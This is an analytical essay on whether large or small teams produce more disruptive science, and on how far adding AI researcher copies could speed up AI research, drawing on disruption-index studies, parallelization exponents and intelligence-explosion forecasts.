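In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over the decades. Critics replied that their disruption index was picking up changes in reference lists. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing those references, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found that a bug in the plotting software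 had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the 2023 study's charts. Without those papers, the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost vanished. Holst and colleagues also looked up 100 papers listed as having no references and found that 93 did have them.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics had used a different and worse database, which included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. The database Park, Leahey and Funk used also contained 48 of the 100 papers, with proper references for 45 of them. When they excluded every work without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

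The second criticism concerns citation inflation, the growth in citations as scientists publish more papers with longer reference lists. Suppose the paper that scored 0.4 had also cited a popular textbook. One of the six papers that had cited only our paper also cites the textbook, as do 40 papers on other subjects. F falls to 5, B rises to 3 and R rises to 42, so the score falls to 2/50 = 0.04, though the paper is no less original.

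Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tested this with the journal *PNAS*, which from 2011 published some articles in a longer, online-only format. These articles had 39% more references and disruption scores closer to zero, and the extra references explained the whole difference in scores. They then analysed 7.8 million papers, allowing for references and citations. Larger teams scored as slightly more disruptive, but the gap between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. They argue that the 2019 study made the effect of team size look large by ranking papers in percentiles, because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change moves a paper past many others.

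Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced this result and attributed it to counting citations for only five years. When they counted citations for ten years or more, larger teams were again less disruptive, even for the same set of papers. They suggest that small teams' work takes longer to be recognised.

The argument resumed in October 2026 with Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Larger teams then scored higher for disruption, whether citations were counted for two years or thirty. The method may favour large teams. A solo author who cites ten works probably chooses the most important ones, while a random ten from a list of forty will often leave out the paper's main predecessor, which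 makes the paper look more disruptive.

Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which applies the formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. The average rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old one.

In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied that the new index classes almost all important papers as disruptive. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classed as developing earlier work, the new one classed 106 as disruptive. This happens because minor references dominate the average. If 1,000 later papers cite a paper, and only 20 papers have ever cited one of its references, the paper's score against that reference must be at least 0.96. A paper that scores −0.6 against one major predecessor and has nine such minor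 references would average at least 0.80.

They also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that teams were more likely than solo authors to land in the bottom 5% on the old index. This is evidence that teams do more of the strongly developing work, but not that they do less of the disruptive kind. Large teams' papers also get more citations, and Nobel papers, which are heavily cited, are unusually common at both ends of the scale.

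More basically, *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the concept is too vague to measure, and cites a study in which such indices did not match researchers' own assessments of their work. Even so, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 105 studies of how disruptiveness has changed over time, including some that used text, product designs or music instead of citations, and most reported a decline. AI research after 2014 was one of the exceptions. This inventory shares authors with the 2023 study.

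Whether larger teams produce more or less disruptive work remains unsettled, because the answer depends on how researchers correct for references. The finding that large teams build on newer and more popular work is more certain, since none of these criticisms applies to it.

### Flat, hierarchical and remote teams

Teams of the same size can differ greatly in how many members do the thinking. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, measured this using 89,575 statements in which authors described who did what. They counted anyone who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research as a leader, and divided the number of leaders by team size, so a team of ten with two leaders has a ratio of 0.2. They then trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16 million other papers.

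Flatter teams, in which a larger share of members lead, combined topics in more unusual ways and did less developing work. The same pattern appeared when the same person moved between flat and hierarchical teams, after allowing for team size. The result on developing work relies on the disputed index, but the result on unusual topic combinations does not. The share of teams in which fewer than half the members lead rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015.

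Distance between team members seems to explain only a small part of the difference in disruption between local and distant teams. Lin, Frey and Wu studied 20 million papers and found that the share with a positive disruption score fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. After they adjusted for field, period, team size and the individual authors, the shares were 20.4% and 19.5%. Petersen and colleagues object that the study did not adjust for the number of references.

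Scientists' roles changed more. When the same scientists moved from an on-site team to a remote one, the share who helped to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the share who performed experiments hardly changed. Lin, Frey and Wu think that early ideas are hard to put into words, so people develop them better face to face, whereas technical work on a settled plan is easier to share remotely.

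### Team size in machine learning

AI papers had 2.5 authors on average in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the average number of authors on NeurIPS papers roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, while the number of accepted papers grew about fiftyfold. Machine learning has therefore taken on new researchers mainly by running more projects at once rather than by enlarging each one. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that nearly all the recent growth in computer science papers comes from more people publishing, not from each person publishing more.

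The largest projects involve far more people than these averages. Hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5, whereas the first paper on variational autoencoders had two authors and a near-duplicate paper had three.

AI tools may now be reversing the trend towards larger teams. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) covers preprints in eight subject areas, including computer science. The share with a single author fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026. It rose in all eight areas, so the increase is not simply due to some fields growing faster than others. Alsudais does not try to identify the cause.

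*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) presents some evidence that AI is replacing coauthors. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the decline in solo papers slowed or reversed in 23 of 26 fields, including computer science. Chemistry and physics, which depend more on laboratory work and instruments, hardly changed. The shift included authors who had previously published only with others. They stayed close to their earlier subjects but covered a narrower range.

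Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people took part in each task than the earlier trend would predict, and each person did a narrower range of tasks. Most of the change occurred in newly formed teams, and it was much smaller in teams whose members had all worked together before.

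Other evidence points towards more collaboration. In the social sciences, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) found that researchers who wrote with AI had more coauthors per year after 2022. In the model in Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* (2026), AI can make teams larger or smaller. Cheaper execution lets a laboratory take on more work, which requires more people, but AI also takes over some of the tasks those people did. With Fourie's benchmark numbers, in a field where AI could eventually do every task except leading, teams grow until AI does about 93% of the work and then shrink. Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on team size through 2025, but thinks researchers adopted coding agents too late for one to appear.

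### Which findings apply to AI copies

Several reasons large human teams might be cautious don't apply to copies of a model. Copies don't need the training that partly explains Brooks's law, and they don't compete for credit or worry about their next job. Wu, Wang and Evans suggest that large teams need a steady stream of funding and success, so a failure does them more harm. An agent has no reputation to protect, but the laboratory still pays for its compute, so a manager who has to justify a month's work by a thousand agents may well give them a safe problem.

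One of the main advantages of a human team is that it combines the knowledge of people with different specialities, since no scientist can master them all. A second copy of a model adds working time and another context window, but no expertise that the first one lacked.

The limits on shared context probably apply to AI agents too. Wu, Wang and Evans found that teams made more surprising combinations of distant fields as they grew to between eight and ten members, and fewer beyond that. They suggest that such combinations come more easily from a few people's own experience than from knowledge spread over many people. A single model has read about nearly every field, which should help, but two agents can still miss a connection when each has only half of it in its context window. Agents also share what they know mostly in writing, as remote colleagues often do, though they can write down far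 more of it.

Conformity seems to carry over to agents as well, since they have talked one another out of correct views and crowded into similar lines of work. The effect of hierarchy is harder to judge. A planner directing fifty workers would have a ratio of leaders to members of about 0.02, far lower than in most human teams. Teams with a manager did worse than flat ones in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but Cursor's planners and workers got much further than its leaderless agents. The two results may be compatible, because Cursor's agents were building a known kind of program, which is closer to developing an idea than to finding one. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cursor measured how original the work was.

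Even if small teams are more original, a field need not have fewer researchers. A thousand people can work in parallel as 20 teams of 50 or 200 teams of five. Small teams spend less effort on coordination, but separate groups are more likely to make the same discovery independently. In a small-scale example from Wang and colleagues, ten separate teams of ten agents beat one team of 100.

The studies of human teams also compare papers rather than people. Even if Huang and Xie are right that a ten-author paper is more disruptive on average than a solo paper, ten people working separately might have written several papers in the same time. The disruption index is based on how later authors cite a paper, so it does not measure how long the work took.

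Wu, Wang and Evans also found that successful work by small teams often becomes the basis for later successes by large ones. An AI laboratory could copy this by having hundreds of small groups look for ideas and then assigning a large team to the best ones. The small groups would work almost entirely in parallel, but the large team could not start until one of them had found something worth developing.

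## How much the whole process speeds up with more researchers

Even in a well-organised laboratory, adding human or AI helpers speeds up some activities far more than others. The example below uses made-up figures for a project that takes one researcher 100 days.

| Activity | Days alone | Speed-up | Days with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Debugging | 25 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Waiting for runs | 20 | 1 | 20 |
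| Analysis | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Writing | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Whole project | 100 | 2.4 | 40.8 |

Coding is ten times as fast, but the whole project is only 2.4 times as fast. Waiting used to take a fifth of the total time and now takes half. Halving the wait would save ten more days, while eliminating the remaining coding time would save only four.

If ten agents produced these gains, the parallelization exponent λ for the project would be 0.39, even though no agent duplicated another's work. If ninety more agents then made coding, analysis and writing instantaneous but could not speed up debugging any further, the project would take 32.5 days, and λ for the step from ten agents to a hundred would be only 0.1.

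Adding up the days is only correct if the activities happen one after another. A researcher who works on other projects during every wait has 80 days of work per project without helpers and about 21 with them. Helpers therefore let the researcher finish 3.8 times as many projects a year, though each project still has to wait for its own runs.

The sum also assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each activity. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The table covers the first two. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on whether doing more of one activity can make up for doing less of another.

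### Writing more code instead of doing other work

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated how this would affect researchers' total output if they used to spend half their time coding and AI sped up nothing else.

By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends half their time coding and becomes eight times as fast at it needs 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of the original time, and so works 1.8 times as fast. This assumes that extra code is useless without the thinking and experiments that go with it. Under that assumption, the researcher also produces only 1.8 times as much code, and even infinitely fast coding could at most double it. The calculation therefore applies if researchers code eight times as fast per hour, but not if they produce eight times as much code in total.

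Kwa's main estimate uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics:

output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Here extra code partly replaces other work. For example, a researcher might code and test five versions of a method instead of working out beforehand which is best.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 for left and right shoes and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. If coding is eight times as fast per hour, Kwa's general formula gives a gain of 1.8 at an elasticity of 0, 2.2 at 0.5, 2.8 at 1 and 4.5 at 2. If researchers produce eight times as much code, the gain is between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2. The amount of code is the better starting point because it already reflects how researchers chose to spend their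 time. The range is narrow partly by luck, because the effect of the elasticity in Kwa's formula almost cancels out when output rises about 7.4 times.

The eightfold increase in code is the weak point of this estimate, because AI may write longer code for the same job and researchers may have it write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. In an early-2025 METR study, ten developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for that, and assuming that AI helps less with important code, Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1, though Kwa's central guess is about 2.5. A colleague, Nate Rush, thought the real increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5 times, which gives a gain of 1.6 under Cobb-Douglas.

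### How many researchers equal one fast one

Kwa's figure of 2.8 is a serial gain, equivalent to every researcher doing everything 2.8 times as fast. Hiring more researchers gives a parallel gain, and λ converts between the two. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory would need about eight times as many researchers to get the same speedup.

Economists usually estimate λ from a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995:

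growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates the ratio λ/β for software, where λ measures how much progress speeds up with more research effort and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The best data came from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record every test of a proposed change. These data gave a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That ratio fits λ = 0.83 and β = 1, or λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, so it gives little information about λ alone.

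Forecasters have therefore mostly chosen λ by judgement. Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI might overtake people, used 0.7 in 2023. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, puts it at about 0.55 for the workforces AI companies are likely to have, but also finds 0.4 plausible. Others have suggested values as low as 0.2.

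These numbers are easier to judge when used to estimate how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one equally good researcher who works ten times as fast.

| λ | Researchers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 27 |
| 0.6 | 46 |
| 0.55 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 316 |
| 0.2 | 100,000 |

Finishing a set of unrelated jobs ten times faster takes ten times as many people. If each job needs the previous one's result, no number of people would be enough. Research is a mixture of the two, so it seems reasonable that a tenfold speedup would take a few dozen times as many researchers, but not 100,000 times as many.

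Greenblatt used a similar test to argue that λ depends on the size of the workforce. If λ were 0.4, a thousand researchers would equal one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a company like OpenAI. They would also equal a hundred researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which Greenblatt finds fairly reasonable. The same percentage increase in staff probably helps a team of five more than a company of thousands. In the search for a faulty change by halving, λ also fell as testers were added.

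The test also gives an odd result for a high estimate of λ. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average the results of an earlier study of three areas of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If λ measures the gain from parallel work, 1.40 means that five ordinary researchers could match one who works ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues need only the balance between λ and β for their forecast. They warn that compute grew alongside the number of researchers in the period studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from compute.

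*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* calculates that a heavier penalty for parallel work adds five years to the model's timeline if everything else stays the same.

### Duplication and scarce compute

Some published exponents also include the effect of having fewer processors per researcher. If a laboratory doubles its researchers but not its processors, each researcher can run half as many experiments, so progress less than doubles even if nobody repeats anyone else's work.

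Forethought uses separate exponents for losses from working in parallel and for dependence on compute. It sets the first, λ, to 0.6 and the second, α, to 0.5, where α is the share of software progress that comes from researchers' thinking instead of compute for experiments. Doubling the number of researchers therefore multiplies progress by 2 to the power λα = 0.3. Under these assumptions, matching one researcher who works ten times faster takes 46 people, because the shortage of compute holds back the fast researcher as much as the larger group. Using 0.3 in place of λ would wrongly give more than 2,000.

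The distinction also separates the two advantages of AI workers, their number and their speed. In the scenario that Forethought put to five researchers, 30 copies of each employee think 30 times as fast. The formula gives a speedup of 30^0.3 = 2.8 from the extra copies and a larger one, 30^0.5 = 5.5, from the faster thinking, or about 15 when multiplied. Forethought's simulations use a more cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

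There is little evidence on α. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, thought that having a tenth of the compute would make them 40% slower, which implies an exponent for compute of 0.22. Sholto Douglas's guess about Gemini implies an exponent of 0.7. Both could be right, because the first figure is for individuals losing compute and the second is for a whole programme gaining it.

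Greenblatt's version has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Kwa uses it to convert the 2.8 into an overall speed-up of 1.8. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, but its range of 1.5 to 2.8 would fit many other exponents. In a note on an economics paper that two of its researchers co-wrote, METR (2026) names the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the chain.

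### The slow corporation

Nobody can yet observe a laboratory with 200,000 AI researchers, so Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland proposed imagining the opposite. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes three companies that use the same total amount of compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
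| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Today's median | Today's mixture | World's best |
| Processors (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent AI workers who think 50 times as fast as people, and so do 50 years of thinking in one. NormalCorp could probably match SlowCorp's week of work in a tenth of its year or less. The argument is that if losing that much labour makes progress ten times slower, gaining it should make progress at least ten times faster. The post's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast.

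The comparison cuts SlowCorp's staff fivefold but increases AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold, because extra people help less in large organisations. This amounts to assuming λ = 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, which makes each step worth a little over three times as much labour.

With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, researchers who think 50 times as fast speed up progress 8.6 times. Having 50 times as many researchers multiplies that by 1.9, for a total of about 16 before counting their higher quality. So a fiftyfold larger workforce by itself would not quite double the pace, even on assumptions that lead to a very fast speed-up.

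The paper considers whether its comparison might be lopsided. If a farmer has the right balance of land and water, losing most of the water ruins the harvest, while gaining a hundred times as much hardly helps. A laboratory that has matched its staff to its processors may be in the same position. The paper argues that this probably makes little difference, because compute for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, so today's balance can't be the only one that works. One reader replied that compute per experiment had grown too, so the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which may be the real limit, had not risen in the same way.

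A second reply was that SlowCorp fails partly because the change is sudden. It has 625,000 processors per researcher, and its staff would have no idea what to do with them in a week. A company that had always been short of people would have automated its sweeps long ago and designed training runs that finish in a day. The reader who raised this thought AutomatedCorp would hardly have this problem, since it has so much time to adjust, and so the comparison with SlowCorp exaggerates the speed-up.

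The best defence of the thought experiment is that people have no reason to think their own speed is special. Beings who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could run the same thought experiment about becoming us, and could raise the same objections. This moves the burden of proof onto anyone who thinks that returns to labour collapse just above the present level, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the speedup. One commenter pointed out that the guesses depend on the shape of the tree of dependencies between discoveries. Extra workers achieve little if the tree is deep and narrow, but can work around almost any slow branch if it is wide. Greenblatt doubted that toy models of such trees would improve on evidence from economics.

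Chan and colleagues make a shorter version of the argument, saying that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today or if today's researchers worked ten times more slowly. At λ = 0.5, the second change would slow progress more, because having a tenth of the researchers is like having everyone work only 3.2 times more slowly.

### Trammell's ceiling

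Every estimate so far assumes that more researchers always help, if only slightly. Trammell argues that at any given time there is a limit. In his model the research effort that counts is the smaller of two quantities:

effective effort = min(researchers and their equipment, parallelization technology).

Parallelization technology is anything that lets people or agents divide, coordinate and recombine their work, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. It limits how many researchers can usefully work at once, and adding more beyond that limit does not help until the technology improves.

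Whether the ceiling matters depends on how fast it rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases, which Chan and colleagues' numbers help illustrate. Suppose AI does all the research, so that each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

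Now add a ceiling that binds from the start:

- If it also doubles with each doubling of software quality, or rises faster, nothing changes.
- If it rises by 80% each time, progress still accelerates, but takes nearly three years to become ten times as fast.
- If it rises by 65%, progress continues at a constant rate and never accelerates.

The arithmetic is an illustration that does not come from Trammell, and it depends on the ratio of λ to β being 1.4. If the ratio were 0.83, the value for Stockfish, progress would slow down even without a ceiling.

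Trammell doesn't estimate where the ceiling is. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone could run AI workers equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands of people. If laboratories could already use that many, the ceiling would not matter for some time. Trammell expects a large one-time jump, because AI copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training. He also notes that AI researchers could speed up progress by becoming more intelligent, which the ceiling does not prevent.

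Davidson and Daniel Eth, who used the standard model in their 2025 work, have partly accepted this criticism. They are co-authors of Chan's paper, whose supplement cites Trammell and acknowledges that such models may fail for extremely large amounts of labour. Economists have tested the models on growth of a few percent a year, and taken literally, the models allow infinite labour to produce infinite progress in a finite time. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also warn against applying the formula far outside the range of past data.

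Trammell proposes two ways to find the ceiling. One is to give increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to improve a well-defined system, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and see when extra agents stop helping. Repeating this with better coordination software would show how far the ceiling moves. The other is to take the speedrun's past improvements and test whether each works without the others. Researchers could have developed the independent improvements at the same time, but they probably had to develop those that depend on one another in order.

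Existing experiments cover only part of this. Wang and colleagues' teams of 100 agents did worse than teams of 64, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues gained almost nothing by going from four agents to eight, but neither group tested thousands of agents on one problem. There is better evidence that the limit on gains from adding agents can be raised. In *AReaL-RSI*, agents that shared their experience and took specialised roles wrote graphics-card routines that ran in 2% to 28% less time than those of agents working independently. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model in teams, rewarding every agent for the team's joint result before a deadline. On a test of finding facts on the web, adding up to eight other agents raised the model's score from 19% to 28%. The score of Nemotron 3 Super, built on the same base model without this training, fell from 17% to 12%, though its single agent ran on different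 software.
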